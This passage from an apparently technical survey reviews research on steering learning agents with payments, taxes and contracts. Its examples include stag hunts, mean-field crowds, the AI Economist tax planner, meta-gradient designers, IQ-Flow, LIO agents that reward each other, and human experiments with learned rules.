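In each round of this game, either one of the n players plays alone or the whole group plays, and all n + 1 possibilities are equally likely. Players cannot tell which has happened. A player who is alone gets ½ for choosing hare and 0 for choosing stag. In the group, players choose in turn, starting with a random player. If they all choose stag, each gets 1, but as soon as one chooses hare, the round ends and everyone gets 0. The game has two equilibria, one where everyone chooses stag and one where everyone chooses hare, and the expected payoff is twice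 as high in the first.

Suppose everybody chooses hare and the designer wants to persuade one player to switch to stag. Paying the player to choose stag when alone would work, but players would be alone just as often after they had all switched, so the payments would never stop.

The designer could instead pay a player who chooses stag in the group when the next player chooses hare. The designer then pays nothing once everyone chooses stag. But while the others choose hare, a player gets to choose in the group only if it goes first, which happens 1/n as often as being alone. A player that switches to stag loses ½ whenever it is alone, so the payment must exceed n/2. With 100 players, that is more than 50 times the largest payoff in the game.

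The solution is to let the cap grow with the number of rounds, T. Each agent gets α if everyone follows the target. If any agent departs from it, the agents that followed it each get a large payment P. P grows like T^(1/8). Average payments shrink like T^(−1/8), and departures shrink faster, like T^(−1/4).

These guarantees apply only after a very large number of rounds. The theorem requires α = 4√Z·ε^(1/4) to be at most 1, where Z is the number of ways a round can end and ε is now each agent's average regret. If Z is 4 and ε is 1/√T, α falls to 1 after about 17 million rounds, and P is then 32. Zhang and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, so a more careful proof might reduce these numbers considerably.

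### Advice and simulations

In a *mixed* equilibrium, players choose at random with particular probabilities, and payments alone may not be enough to get them there. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, while a third party loses 10 whenever they match. The best equilibrium overall is for both to choose at random, so that they match only half the time, but learners can easily settle on matching every time. To stop them, the designer would have to offer more than 2 for a mismatch and to keep paying.

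The designer can solve this by privately recommending an action to each agent, as in k-implementation. Following the recommendation is then a strategy with no randomness, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the same payment rules can make learners adopt it. The designer therefore needs a private channel to each agent as well as money.

Their simulations gave much better results than the worst-case bounds. They used a three-player poker game, a smuggling game, a small version of Battleship and a game in which two drivers compete for passengers. The designer computed the best equilibrium in advance and paid nothing for the first ten rounds. In most cases, a cap of 8 or less brought the agents to the exact target after a finite number of rounds. Higher caps worked faster but led to larger payments.

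All the simulated agents used the same learning algorithm, CFR+, so these results provide little evidence about populations whose agents learn in different ways. In the poker game, where one player's gain is another's loss, the designer aimed for the equilibrium that was best for the first player. The choice of target can therefore favour one owner, as can the choice of potentials.

### Agents with short memories

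*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies *Markovian agents*, whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and current rewards, including the designer's payments. Several popular training methods fit this description. The paper points out that a no-regret learner, by contrast, usually has to process its entire history, while people give too much weight to recent experience.

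One such method is *natural policy gradient*, which makes an action more likely if it currently does better than the agent's average. A designer who knows that agents learn this way can set payments that make underused actions do better than average. Huang and colleagues prove that with enough rounds and large enough payments, the designer can bring these agents arbitrarily close to a target strategy, even if the target is not an equilibrium.

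This guarantee applies to the agents' strategies at the end of a fixed number of rounds. If the target is not an equilibrium, the agents will have a reason to leave it when the payments stop.

The designer may not know how the agents learn. Huang and colleagues assume that the designer knows the game and has a finite list of possible learning rules that includes the true one. The designer can simulate every rule on the list as often as it likes, but gets only one run with the real agents. It uses the simulations to train a strategy that chooses each payment based on everything the agents have done so far.

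The test used a stag hunt in which two successful hunters each receive a payoff of 5. The agents were either slow learners, with an average learning rate of 0.7, or fast learners, with an average rate of 1.0. Each run lasted 500 rounds, and the table gives averages over 25 starting points. Success means ending within 0.01 of the best possible result.

| Designer's strategy | Success, slow learners | Total paid, slow | Success, fast learners | Total paid, fast |
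|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained for slow learners** | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| **Trained for fast learners** | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| **Trained to work out which they are** | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A designer almost always failed after wrongly assuming that the agents learned fast, and overpaid by nearly half after wrongly assuming that they learned slowly. The adaptive strategy avoided most of the failures and most of the overpayment, but it only had to distinguish between two possibilities.

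Huang and colleagues also tested a stag hunt on a grid, where the agents used neural networks and the designer saw only their recent moves. The agents learned to hunt the stag when they received payments, but went after hares otherwise.

### Steering a large crowd

Methods that track every agent become impractical when there are thousands of them. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, use a *mean-field game*. In this model, the many agents are interchangeable, and each one's reward depends on the others only through the overall distribution of their situations and actions. They also assume that the other agents do not affect how an agent moves from one situation to another.

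Suppose agents choose between two routes and have no preference of their own. The designer wants half on each, but 80% currently take the first. One of the paper's payment rules starts with each route's shortfall (its target share minus its current share), which is −0.3 for the first and 0.3 for the second. It then adds 0.3 to both so that neither payment is negative. Agents who take the first route receive nothing, and those who take the second receive 0.6. When the agents are split evenly, both payments are zero.

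Widmer and colleagues assume that the designer knows neither the agents' rewards nor how their actions change their situations. In each round, the designer sees the distribution of the crowd and a noisy record of one randomly chosen agent. It considers every model of the game that fits the data so far, picks the strategy that looks best under the most favourable of these models, and steers the crowd towards it. If the strategy does worse than expected, the designer still gains data that improve its model.

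Because the target changes during the run, ordinary no-regret behaviour is not enough. Suppose action A pays 1 more than B for the first 5,000 rounds, and B pays 1 more than A for the next 5,000. An agent that always chooses A has no regret over the whole run, because always choosing B would have earned the same. But its regret over the second half alone is 5,000. Widmer and colleagues therefore assume that agents have low regret over every stretch of rounds, which some simple learning programs achieve.

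Under this assumption, with typical learners, the designer's total shortfall grows like T^(3/4), so the average shortfall shrinks like T^(−1/4). If the agents have no rewards of their own, the average payment also goes to zero.

If agents have their own rewards and the target is not an equilibrium, the designer must keep paying, because the agents would move away from the target once the payments stopped. Widmer and colleagues compare the designer's spending with the cost of topping up every action to the largest reward in the game, and prove that the average excess approaches zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the largest payoff is 3, topping up mutual cooperation costs 1 per player per round. This equals the minimum under k-implementation, so learning does not make cooperation cheaper.

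The benchmark can be wasteful in other games. In the earlier game with two service providers, the agent on the slow provider would receive 2 per round, although well-chosen promises secure that outcome without any payment. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other schemes may cost less.

### Charging as well as paying

A designer with the authority to tax can do better. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies agents who choose a quantity, such as how much electricity to use, and whose costs depend on one another's choices. "Regret" here means how far the designer's results fall short of what it could have achieved if it had known the agents' costs from the start.

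Suppose an agent that chooses x bears a cost of x², so it would choose x = 0 on its own, but the designer wants x = ½. The designer pays the agent x − ½, which is a charge if x is below ½. The agent's net cost is then x² − x + ½, which is lowest at x = ½, where the payment is zero. However, the agent now bears a cost of ¼ instead of 0, so an owner who was free to leave would stay only if the designer added a payment of at least ¼.

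To set the right rate, the designer must know the agent's *marginal cost* at the target, or how much its cost would rise with a little more activity. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that marginal costs are polynomials of a known degree with unknown coefficients, and that agents immediately reach the equilibrium of each round's game. The designer tries random rates until it has enough data, then sets rates using its estimates. It returns to random rates whenever its data fall below a rising threshold.

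The designer's total squared shortfall after t rounds grows no faster than √t·log t. Ignoring constants, this averages about 0.09 per round at t = 10,000, so a typical shortfall would be about 0.3, the square root of 0.09. The number of rounds with random rates grows at the same pace, so they would make up roughly 9% of the first 10,000 rounds.

An earlier paper, *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), covers only agents whose costs are independent and gives a weaker bound of t^(2/3)·log t on the squared distance from the target. In 100 simulated runs with three agents, errors and regret fell at about the predicted rates. When the random rates varied too little, however, the average regret hardly fell during the simulation.

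In the later paper, ten simulation runs with three interacting agents also matched the predicted rates. In another test, the agents' true costs involved sines and cosines, which the designer's polynomials could only approximate. The error in the incentive levelled off above zero, so a designer whose model is slightly wrong can expect small errors in its offers to persist.

### When owners see the scheme coming

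As in policy teaching, an owner may hold out for better offers. The theorems of Zhang and colleagues give some protection against this because the designer fixes the bonus in advance and does not raise it when agents refuse. Each refusal therefore loses the agent at least α in one-action games and does not improve later offers. The bounds also hold for any behaviour with limited regret, whatever the owner's motive.

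A designer that adjusts the bonus in response to the departures it observes, as in their simulations, loses part of this protection. Suppose an agent is indifferent apart from the bonus, and the designer raises the bonus from 0.1 to 0.5 after the agent has refused for 100 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that complies from the start collects 100, while one that refuses for the first 100 rounds collects 450. The second agent's regret is only 10, or 0.01 per round, so it still looks like a no-regret learner.

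An owner with several agents has another reason to hold out. If all three of an owner's agents comply with a bonus of 0.1 each, the owner collects 0.3 per round. If one departs, the other two collect 1.1 each, and the total of 2.2 may exceed what the owner loses from the departure. The theorem assumes that no agent has high regret, but the departing agent would, because its owner cares about the total across all three.

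Huang and colleagues come closest to testing the problem. In one simulation, the designer needed ten agents to cooperate, including some "avaricious" ones that learned more slowly when payments exceeded a threshold, which let them collect payments for longer. Each agent had one of three types, which gave 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The designer identified the types almost perfectly within 30 rounds by choosing payments that would help reveal them, whereas with random payments this took more than 300. The designer then did about as well as one who had known the types from the start.

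However, these agents followed fixed rules that were on the designer's list. A shrewder owner could have its agent imitate a different type for the first 30 rounds, and the simulation does not show what would happen in that case.

The method of Vasileiou and colleagues is more exposed to manipulation, because the designer updates its estimates only in the rounds with random rates. Suppose the designer wants an activity level of x = ½, and an agent with a cost of x² behaves in those rounds as if its cost were 2x². The designer concludes that the marginal cost at ½ is 2 instead of 1 and pays the agent 2(x − ½). In the remaining rounds, the agent can choose x = 1, receive 1 and bear a cost of 1. Its net cost is then 0, instead of the ¼ it would bear if it had behaved truthfully. The designer gets twice the activity it wanted and pays for the excess. Vasileiou and colleagues exclude this behaviour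 by assuming that agents always play the equilibrium of the current round.

Holding out is least attractive when there are many agents. One agent among 10,000 changes the distribution by at most 0.01 percentage points, so its refusal has almost no effect on later offers, and it gives up payments in the meantime. Owners could influence the designer only if many of them refused together or one of them controlled a large share of the agents.

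## Simulations in which a central designer learns the incentives

Most steering methods start from a game, or a family of games, that the designer can write down, but many environments are too complicated for that. Since about 2018, researchers have also tried filling a simulation with learning agents and having a separate program learn which incentives lead to good results.

The set-up has two levels. At the lower level, each agent adjusts its policy to maximise its own reward plus an incentive. At the upper level, the designer adjusts the *incentive function*, the rule that turns the designer's observations into payments and fines, to improve some measure of the group's results. The two levels are difficult to train together because every change in the incentives changes what the agents should do, and the behaviour of agents that are still learning is misleading evidence of what an incentive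 will eventually achieve.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, have the designer predict how each agent will learn from a payment. Let θᵢ be the numbers that determine agent i's policy, and θₚ the numbers that determine the designer's payments. Vᵢ is the agent's expected payoff from the game, Vᵢᵖ is its expected payment from the designer, and V is the sum of the agents' payoffs without any payments. An agent that learns by simple gradient ascent, with step size ηᵢ, changes its policy by

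Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ),

where ∇ᵢ is the rate of change with respect to θᵢ. Payments have no direct effect on V, so the designer looks at what V will be after every agent has taken one such step. For small steps, this is approximately

V(θ + Δθ) ≈ V(θ) + Σᵢ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV.

The designer influences only the steps Δθᵢ, and only through the payments Vᵢᵖ. Its gradient is therefore

∇ₚV(θ + Δθ) ≈ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV.

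The designer calculates how a small change in its payment rule would alter each agent's next step, and multiplies this by how much the group gains when the agent moves that way. It then adds up the results for all the agents and adjusts the payment rule in the direction that helps the group most.

In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 to a lone defector and 0 to the other player, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating always loses 1 and raises the total payoff by 2. Suppose an agent adjusts its probability of cooperating directly, with a step size of 0.01, and the designer pays a bonus b for cooperating. The agent's next step is 0.01 × (b − 1). Raising b by 1 moves that step 0.01 further towards cooperation, which adds 0.02 to the total payoff. The designer therefore keeps raising the bonus, and the agent begins to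 cooperate more once b exceeds 1.

### Which games stay cooperative without payments

Baumann and colleagues tested this rule on pairs of agents that started with a 25% chance of cooperating. The designer could pay or fine each agent up to 3 per round. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, and Chicken. In Chicken, each player wants to defect against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

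| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No designer, 4,000 episodes** | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| **Designer active, 4,000 episodes** | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| **Designer then switched off for 4,000 more** | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| **Designer may only redistribute** | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |

The agents reliably kept cooperating after the payments stopped only in the stag hunt, because it is the only one of the three games in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, they went back to defecting.

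The designer spent less as training went on. At first it rewarded cooperation, which cost little because cooperation was rare. When cooperation became common, the designer switched from rewarding it to fining defection. Fines cost little when few agents defect, but only a designer with authority over the agents can impose them.

Redistribution did worst in the stag hunt, where the designer needs to make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less attractive. Moving money between two agents that behave identically does neither. The results varied widely between runs, consistent with seven successes and three complete failures.

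The method also worked with ten agents in a larger prisoner's dilemma. But when the designer had to estimate the gradients from samples of play, mutual cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average amount of payments and fines rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round.

### Searching over tolls

A designer can also ignore how agents learn and look only at their final behaviour. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) pick an incentive function, train simulated agents until their behaviour settles, and score the outcome. They then use *Bayesian optimisation* to choose the next incentive function to try. This method fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks a candidate whose predicted score is high or still uncertain.

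Mguni and colleagues prove that a best incentive function exists for *Markov potential games*. In these games, a single function captures what every agent gains by changing its own policy, so maximising that function gives an equilibrium. Many congestion models have this property.

One experiment used a road network with 8 junctions and 13 roads, based on part of London. Each agent wanted to cross the network quickly, and the designer wanted traffic to spread evenly over certain roads. After 150 rounds of search, the designer had found three roads to toll, and the agents' total welfare was much higher than without tolls. In another experiment, 2,000 agents chose where to go, as freelance taxi drivers do. Without incentives, they clustered in the desirable places. With the learned incentives, their distribution almost matched the one the designer wanted.

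The designer can run the search without information about the agents' learning programs, but needs a simulator that reproduces their behaviour. Mguni and colleagues assume that the designer knows the agents' goals or has a good approximation to them. This assumption is plausible for commuters who want to get to work quickly, but less so for a firm's purchasing agent.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

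Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained a planner to set income taxes. Four agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. The most skilled agent earns 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled earns 11.3. Each run has ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end, the program divides the revenue equally among the agents.

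The planner's score is the total number of coins multiplied by an equality index, which is 1 if all agents have the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything. The planner learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, at the same time as the agents. This training was unstable, so Zheng and colleagues first trained the agents without taxes and then gradually raised the maximum tax rate from 10% to 100%.

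The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez formula, which economists use to derive tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. Part of the advantage over the Saez formula came from trade, because under the Saez taxes the most skilled builder gathered more of its own materials and bought less from the poorer agents.

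The agents also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 60% on the first 10 coins in a period and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 12 in tax, but one that earns nothing in the first and 20 in the second pays 8. The agents learned to shift income this way under both the Saez taxes and the learned taxes. Zheng and colleagues point out that the learned taxes still performed best.

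Later versions support the method but suggest smaller gains. In *The AI Economist* (2021), the improvement over the Saez formula in one layout was just over 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. In the journal version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the planner also finds the theoretically optimal tax in one-step economies, where economists can calculate it.

### Learning through the agents' updates

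Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for a designer. An incentive changes behaviour only after the agents have learned from it, so the designer's score in the episode when it pays the agents does not show whether the payment worked.

Their designer uses a *meta-gradient*, a gradient taken through another program's learning step. The agents play an episode, update their policies, and play another episode with the new policies. The designer judges the update by the second episode and traces the result back through the update to the incentives that caused it. Baumann and colleagues' method uses the same idea, but this one works with neural networks and longer games. The older method became numerically unstable when Yang and colleagues tried to extend it to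 such games.

A game called Escape Room illustrates the problem. An agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. With five agents and two required at the lever, the highest possible total is 3 × 10 − 2 = 28. The designer must give each lever-puller slightly more than 1, so its own score is at most about 26.

The meta-gradient designer reached this level. It also reached the maximum of about 40 with ten agents when five were required at the lever. A designer using ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the designer's settings. In Cleanup, where agents collect apples that grow only if somebody clears away waste, the meta-gradient designer got one of two agents to clean while the other harvested.

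The results in the simulated economy were less clear-cut. The meta-gradient designer beat both US federal tax rates and a reimplementation of Zheng and colleagues' planner when taxes were not introduced gradually. When they were, one of the four runs collapsed late in training. Contrary to the original result, the reimplemented planner did not beat the federal rates even when taxes were introduced gradually. Yang and colleagues suggest that the planner's settings are hard to tune.

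One run also shows why letting such a designer learn on a real economy would be risky. Early on, it raised its score by taxing skilled agents until everybody had nearly the same income. Those agents then worked less, and activity was near its lowest around episode 8,900. By episode 100,000, the designer had found better taxes and production had recovered.

### Learning from records of play

*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) removes the designer's need for access to the agents' internal workings. The designer records situations, actions and rewards, and uses these records to estimate which action would be best for the group and which would be best for the agent under the current incentives. Where the two differ, it changes the incentives until the agent's best action is also best for the group.

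IQ-Flow removed the dilemma from repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt. In Escape Room, it reached 28 with five agents and 45 with ten. Yang and colleagues reported the same outcomes as 26 and 40 because they subtracted the payments. When Guresti and colleagues implemented Yang and colleagues' meta-gradient designer, they could not reproduce its success with ten agents, and it did about as badly as having no incentives.

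In two-player Cleanup, IQ-Flow matched the performance of agents trained on a shared reward, the upper limit for comparison, and avoided giving the harvester unnecessary incentives. But its performance became erratic late in training, as the agents' policies drifted away from what the designer had learned. Guresti and colleagues handled this by restarting the agents' learning from scratch every 1,000 episodes, which no outside designer could do to other people's agents.

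They also tested a fixed incentive function that they had already trained. New agents learned faster and did better with it than with a shared reward. A fixed function would suit independent owners better, because they could inspect it before joining and would have no reason to hold out for better incentives.

IQ-Flow works without access to the agents' programs, but it requires a record of each agent's own reward at every step, which an outside designer would rarely have.

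### A supply chain and a search for contracts

Later work has moved towards business problems and searches that need less computation. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews learned taxes alongside learned auctions. *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives* (Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville, 2024) simulates three factories that buy parts from two suppliers. One supplier is cheap but has limited capacity, and if every factory uses it, deliveries run late for all of them. A learning manager can pay factories to order from particular suppliers.

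Over ten runs, the factories' average score, including the manager's payments, rose from 0.505 without the manager to 0.625 with it. Excluding the payments, the score with the manager was 0.617, so the manager paid about 0.008 per factory for an improvement of 0.112. The manager's objective subtracted what it paid, and its own score rose by 20.1%.

*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for good contracts in a version of Cleanup with five harvesters. The designer could recruit up to five cleaners and pay them from a tax on the harvesters' rewards. The search used only 20 simulations, ten of which were starting points, and each simulation trained all the agents under one contract.

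This is also the only one of these studies that builds the participation constraint into the search. Each harvester must do at least as well as it would without the contract, and each cleaner must receive at least a minimum return. The statistical model predicts both how well a contract will perform and how likely it is to meet these conditions, and the search looks for contracts that do well on both.

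Under the best contract, the designer recruited five cleaners with a 4% tax. Harvesters earned 49.96 each on average, compared with 30.27 when the designer recruited nobody. Cleaners earned only 0.28, which was enough because the experimenters had set the minimum they would accept at zero. An owner who could send an agent to harvest instead would want far more, so the payment needed to recruit cleaners depends heavily on what they could earn elsewhere.

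### Applying learned rules to people

Two projects tested their learned rules on people playing for real money. Zheng and colleagues recruited US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Groups of four played a simplified version of the economy under four tax systems in random order, and earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour. This version had no trading, and the learned tax was a fixed schedule rather than a planner that adjusted the rates. The researchers divided the income thresholds by three because people produced less than the simulated agents.

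In the first batch, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In the second, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on a welfare measure that gives poorer players more weight. These results are encouraging for a tax designed entirely in simulation, although they don't reproduce the planner's 16% advantage over the Saez formula.

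The analysis left out 14 of 125 episodes because total production was below 1,000 coins. Zheng and colleagues had seen signs of lost connections and inactive players, which was a reason to exclude some episodes. But production was also part of the outcome, so the rule could have favored a tax that discouraged people from working. People also behaved differently from the trained agents. For instance, they often blocked one another from reaching resources, which the agents had learned not to do.

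Zheng and colleagues do not endorse their schedule for the real economy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also presents its results as a proof of concept, not a basis for policy.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, started from people's actual behaviour instead. In each round of their game, four players decide how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines how it is shared. Under equal sharing, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so the game is a social dilemma. One player always receives 10 coins per round, and the other three receive between 2 and 10.

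The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. They then trained a designer to find the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players, and tested that rule on new participants. Each group of four played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which one to use in a paid final block.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
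|---|---|
| **Equal shares for everyone** | 66.2% |
| **Shares in proportion to the amount contributed** | 60.8% |
| **Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's money contributed** | 54.5% |
| **A rule learned from players who maximise their earnings** | 57.2% |
| **Decisions by trained human referees** | 62.4% |

The learned rule mostly rewarded players according to the fraction of their money they contributed, but gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. It had no clear advantage over the third rule in the table when starting incomes were most unequal.

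The comparison with earnings-maximising players is the most relevant to the other studies, whose simulated agents also maximise earnings. When incomes were unequal, the rule learned from such players took little account of the richest player. The richest real players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. When incomes were equal, the two learned rules were about equally popular. A designer who trains on idealised agents may therefore get the incentives wrong when participants' positions differ.

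Koster and colleagues warn that majority voting can favour most people at the expense of a minority, and say they are not proposing that AI systems make policy.

### Where the money comes from

The studies treat the designer's money very differently, so their headline results are not directly comparable.

| Study | Source of the money | Limit | Cost in the designer's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
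| **Baumann and colleagues** | Created from nothing, or moved between agents in one version | 3 per agent per round | Yes, with a weight of 0.0002 |
| **Mguni and colleagues** | Tolls on travellers in the road network | No budget reported for the experiments | In the general formula, but not in the objectives given for the experiments |
| **Zheng and colleagues** | Taxes on the agents, all returned to them | Tax revenue | No, because payments sum to zero |
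| **Yang and colleagues**, Escape Room | Created from nothing | 2 per incentive | Yes, in full |
| **Guresti and colleagues** | Created from nothing | 2 per incentive in the matrix games | Optional penalty |
| **Akatsuka and colleagues** | The manager | No overall budget | Yes, in full |
| **Molina Concha and colleagues** | A tax on harvesters, paid to cleaners | Tax revenue | No, but harvesters must not lose |
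| **Koster and colleagues** | The players' contributions plus 60% growth | The common fund | No, only votes count |

A weight of 0.0002 means that payments barely affect the designer's objective. Paying both agents the maximum of 3 would lower it by less than 0.001, while moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise it by 4. Baumann and colleagues also note that, without a limit on payments, the designer could always remove the dilemma by paying each agent whatever the other earns. With both agents cooperating, this would cost 6 per round, which is three times the minimum under k-implementation and more than the 4 that the agents gain.

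Taxes avoid this problem but have other drawbacks. The main score in the simulated economy measures coins and equality but not how hard the agents work for their coins. The most skilled agent also pays more in tax than it gets back, so it would have reason to leave if it could.

### Owners who choose how to train their agents

None of these simulations includes an owner who sees the incentives and then retrains or withdraws an agent. In Escape Room, the owners of the two lever-pullers might want to do so. Each lever-puller ends up with almost nothing, because the designer's incentive only slightly exceeds the penalty for pulling a lever, while the other three agents get 10 each. Which agents take which role depends on chance events in training.

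Instead of relying on chance, an owner could train its agent in advance never to pull the lever. If the others kept learning, two of them would still end up pulling it, and the owner would collect 10. But if four of the five owners did this, the door would never open. To prevent that, the designer might have to pay lever-pullers about 11 each instead of 1, so that they earn nearly as much as the others.

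Yang and colleagues do not address whether agents will reveal their preferences honestly. They argue that everybody in a social dilemma may already know the payoffs, and that an agent's preferences are just its reward function, which the incentives change. This makes sense if the agent is the only party involved, but their paper is about agents trained for "self-interested principals", who have preferences of their own.

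They also argue that reinforcement learners are a good model of future AI systems, since these will probably use reinforcement learning too. But the designer's gradient depends on when and how the agents update. If an owner retrains an agent every few months, or replaces it with another company's model, the agent's behavior will not change as the designer predicted.

An owner could exploit Baumann and colleagues' formula by freezing its agent's policy so that the agent cooperates a quarter of the time. The formula would keep predicting that a larger bonus will make the agent cooperate more, so the designer would keep raising the bonus towards its limit of 3. The owner could then let the agent cooperate and collect the larger bonus until the designer learned to reduce it.

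Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have reason to hide their inner workings. They suggest that the designer could estimate an agent's policy from its actions, but leave testing this to future work. Yang and colleagues propose training a copy of each agent to imitate its behaviour. With either method, the designer could tell that a frozen agent had stopped changing, but not whether its owner was holding out for more money.

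Akatsuka and colleagues state this limitation most directly. They write that real agents might be clever enough to exploit the manager, or might keep their old policies, and that their experiments assume neither happens.

Participants in Koster and colleagues' study came closest to being able to opt out. They could not leave the game, but they could keep their coins rather than contribute them, and the richest players did so when a rule was bad for them. The designer had learned from records of this behavior, so it found a rule under which the richest players kept contributing. Designers of incentives for independently owned agents would need similar records of how owners respond, including which ones leave.

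## Simulated agents that pay each other or sign contracts

The parties can also fund incentives themselves. In a social dilemma, each party has some reason to pay for the others' cooperation. They can reward each other's actions, agree to share what they earn, or sign a contract under which a defector owes the others money. Computer scientists explored these ideas in simulated games between 2020 and 2024, about two decades after economists found that payments between players can fail.

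### Agents that learn to reward each other

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* introduced a method called LIO in 2020. Each LIO agent has a policy that chooses its actions and a separate incentive function that sets the rewards it gives other agents based on what they do.

The policy learns from the agent's own payoff plus the rewards it receives from other agents. The incentive function is trained with the same kind of meta-gradient that Yang and colleagues later used for a central designer, but to increase the giver's own earnings instead of the group's total.

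In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the calculation is much the same as for Baumann and colleagues' designer. If an agent sends its partner a reward g_C for cooperating and g_D for defecting, the partner's probability of cooperating changes in each step by

a(g_C − g_D − 1),

where a is a small positive step size. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver, so the giver keeps raising g_C and lowering g_D until the partner learns to cooperate. The paper proves on this basis that two LIO agents end up cooperating.

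Pairs of LIO agents also came close to full cooperation in simulations. But when an LIO agent played an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating while defecting itself. The joint payoff was close to 3 instead of 4, the same result as when only one player in the prisoner's dilemma makes a promise.

LIO agents also solved small versions of Escape Room. Two agents came close to the highest possible total of 9, and three agents came close to their maximum of 8. Ordinary learners that could send rewards as one of their actions succeeded only sometimes, because they faced the same delay between payment and effect as a central designer using ordinary reinforcement learning.

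In Cleanup, one of two LIO agents cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they did almost as well as agents under a central controller. The experimenters then paired the apple collector with scripted partners to test what it was rewarding. For much of training, it gave more to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses as well, probably because its real partner had stopped missing during training. An owner whose agent paid real money this way could end up paying partners that only pretend to clean.

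### Whether the giver pays

Sending a reward does not reduce an LIO agent's own reward. Instead, the learning rule subtracts a penalty for giving rewards when it updates the incentive function, and the experimenters choose the penalty's weight. In the prisoner's dilemma the weight was zero, so giving rewards carried no penalty. In Cleanup it was 0.0001, so the largest possible reward of 2 added a penalty of 0.0002. In Escape Room it was 1, but the incentive function learned from the penalty at only a tenth of the learning rate used for the benefits.

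The weight has to be small because the rule includes the effects of only one learning step. Suppose the step size a is 0.01 and the partner cooperates half the time. Raising g_C by 1 takes 0.5 per round from the giver immediately but returns only 0.02 per round in the next episode. The partner's extra cooperation would continue in later episodes, but the rule leaves out those gains. If the rule subtracted the full amount given, the giver would stop sending rewards before they had time to work.

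This makes the results hard to apply to separate owners. In the prisoner's dilemma, a real payment of slightly more than 1 for something worth 2 is a good deal, and if both agents pay, the payments cancel. The experiments don't show that LIO agents would find this deal if they had to pay in full. The recipient also can't refuse a reward, though an owner would want to refuse one that came with no money.

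*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can give away part of their own reward as an extra action, so each gift reduces the giver's reward. Wang and colleagues prove that such gifts leave equilibrium behaviour unchanged in one-shot games. Both players choose at the same time, so neither can make a gift depend on what the other does. Giving then brings the giver no benefit, and a selfish player doesn't do it.

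Gifts can still help learners choose between equilibria that already exist. In the stag hunt, they let agents learn to hunt together from a wider range of starting points, although the benefit depends on how risky the game is. Potential-based shaping can have a similar effect, but choosing between existing equilibria does not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

A payment changes the equilibrium only if the payer commits to it before the other player acts. LIO agents have this commitment built in, because the incentive function sends the reward automatically and the policy cannot stop it. But an owner in a one-off encounter would prefer to keep the money after the other side cooperated.

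### Who bears the cost of rewarding and punishing

With more than two agents, each would rather someone else paid. Suppose five agents play Escape Room and two must pull the lever. The other three can each earn 10 by leaving, so any one of them would profit even after paying the lever-pullers slightly more than 2 in total. But each earns more if one of the others pays, so the door may stay shut while they wait.

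Punishment has the same problem. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), an agent can defect, cooperate, or cooperate and also punish defectors, at a cost of k for each one. If agent j defects with probability dⱼ, the learning signal for punishing is weaker than the signal for merely cooperating by

k Σⱼ≠ᵢ dⱼ.

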